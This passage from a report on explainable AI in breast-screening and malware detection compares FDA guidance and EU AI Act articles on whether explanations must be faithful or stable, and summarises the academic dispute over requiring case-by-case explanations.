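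AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives, two laboratories that regularly compare antivirus products, mainly measure how many threats a product stops and how many false alarms it raises. No public test seems to change the evidence behind an alert and check whether the displayed reason changes with it. Nor is there an equivalent of the Norwegian audits. Such an audit would take confirmed attacks from a company's own records and compare the displayed reason with what investigators found.

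### The rules in the United States

The American rule that deals most directly with explanations covers clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients. Congress exempted some of this software from regulation as a medical device in 2016. The FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and issued the current version of its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January.

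AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* notes that software must meet all four of the law's conditions to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other medical signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

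Breast-screening software fails the first condition because it analyses an image, so it is a medical device even if its explanations meet the fourth condition. A supplier therefore can't avoid FDA review by adding a better explanation, and this rule does not require one.

The FDA has a separate regulation for devices that detect and diagnose lesions on radiological images (21 CFR 892.2090). It requires suppliers to test the software's accuracy, including the accuracy of any locations it marks. This covers the same question as the Norwegian audits. A supplier could pass with marks that always lie on the cancer but have no connection with the overall score.

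The fourth condition matters more for software that works from text, such as a program that reads a patient's notes and recommends a referral. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that suppliers describe the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds the software's limitations and patient-specific information to this list.

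Even if a supplier provided everything on this list, the information would not reveal a mismatch like the one in the invented example, where the model gave a woman's symptom as the reason for advice that actually depended on her age. In practice, the FDA's condition seems to require a basis the doctor can check, but not a test of whether the model actually relied on that basis or would state the same one on another run.

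Under the guidance, the FDA will consider whether a decision is urgent and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for the software's recommendation, the National Law Review reports. That is sensible, because even a good explanation doesn't help if the professional has no time to read it.

### The rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, such as breast-screening software, and uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The duties have not yet started. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).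 In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital.

| Article | Duty | Must an explanation be faithful? | Must it be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The supplier makes the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately | Not expressly | No |
| 14 | The supplier designs the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly and overrule it | Perhaps by implication | No |
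| 15 | The supplier makes the system accurate, robust and secure | No | Arguably |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | Arguably | No |

Article 13 requires the supplier's instructions to describe what the system can do to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a product without such a function could comply. It does not require an explanation of each case. If a product shows a heatmap, a regulator could argue that an unfaithful one prevents the hospital from interpreting the output, but the article sets no test or threshold for deciding that.

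Article 14 comes closer to requiring faithfulness, because overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A reader who relies on an unfaithful map misinterprets the output. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A supplier could meet this duty with a warning in the manual, but the experiments with clinicians suggest that awareness alone will not stop them from following a wrong suggestion.

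For altered explanations, the most relevant wording is in Article 15, which requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their "use, outputs or performance". If a saliency map is one of the outputs, this duty covers an attack that changes the map. But the article's list of particular attacks describes manipulated inputs as those designed to make the model "make a mistake". If an attack alters the explanation and leaves the classification correct, a supplier could argue that the model made no mistake. Because the article is aimed at unauthorised outsiders, it also does not cover a supplier that alters its own model's explanations, although other duties, such as those in Article 13, might.

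Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives an individual a right to an explanation, but it doesn't cover breast screening. It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, whereas screening software is high-risk because it is a medical device. If a reader dismissed a woman's cancer because of a misleading mark, she could not use this article to demand an explanation from the hospital. Where the article does apply, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful". A court might interpret this as requiring faithfulness, since a false account of the decision is hardly meaningful. But the explanation concerns the whole decision and the system's role in it, so a deployer might meet the requirement without any attribution.

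Malware classifiers mostly fall outside these rules. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cyber security. A tool that monitors employees for suspicious behaviour might fall under the Act's employment heading, and an employee who lost her job over its output might then have a right under Article 86. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA requires the supplier to give a reason for an ordinary alert about a malicious file.

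### The dispute over requiring explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue against requiring explanations of individual cases in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Like Chanda and colleagues, they object that a heatmap does not show what in the highlighted area affected the model's output. Doctors have to guess, and they tend to assume that it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The explanation method can also fail, and it usually comes with no measure of how often it does.

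Ghassemi and colleagues compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors trust because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, although researchers still disagree about how it works. On this view, a hospital should demand thorough validation of a model's performance, including on patients unlike those in its training data. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults.

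The MASAI trial is the kind of evidence regulators want. If the software's marks on the mammograms had badly misled radiologists, sensitivity would probably have been lower, and researchers could measure that without understanding how the software works.

The first reply is that a radiologist can't decide what to do about an individual woman from a validated score alone. Martiniussen and colleagues calculate that about 93% of the examinations in the top 10% of scores do not show cancer. The radiologist needs a location to judge whether this woman might have cancer and where to point the ultrasound probe. Koch and colleagues describe the difficulty when the radiologist looks at that location and sees nothing. Recalling every such woman would overwhelm the programme, while ignoring the software would mean missing some cancers.

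This is a good argument for marks, but it doesn't show that attributions are needed. A detection mark gives the reader a location, and researchers can measure how often it is right, as the Norwegian audits did. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept such a mark as one more prediction to validate. The comparison with paracetamol is weaker here, because taking a drug doesn't involve deciding whether to overrule it.

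The second reply is about responsibility. Borra and colleagues argue that clinicians can't justify or contest advice they don't understand, which makes it harder to hold them accountable for following it. Koch and colleagues add that overruling a high score could have legal consequences if the woman turns out to have cancer. A reader who overrules a score will want to record why, which is easier if the software has marked a particular spot.

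An unfaithful explanation makes this problem worse, though, because an inquiry would probably blame the reader for dismissing a correct flag even if a misplaced mark had misled her. To assign responsibility fairly, the inquiry would need the mark as she saw it, the software version and some evidence of how often that version's marks are wrong. Record-keeping can provide the first two and validation the third without any further explanation from the model, but both require someone to treat the mark as part of the product's performance.

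Pesapane and colleagues want researchers to state in advance what an explanation is supposed to show, measure whether it does, repeat the test on data from elsewhere, and find out whether it improves decisions. Both sides could probably accept this. Their disagreement about products that hospitals are buying before anyone has done this testing is harder to resolve. If regulators demanded case-by-case explanations now, they would mostly get untested ones, since suppliers could comply by adding Grad-CAM. If regulators demanded only validated performance, they would still have to decide whether the validation must cover the mark, and how long the result holds once the supplier updates the software.
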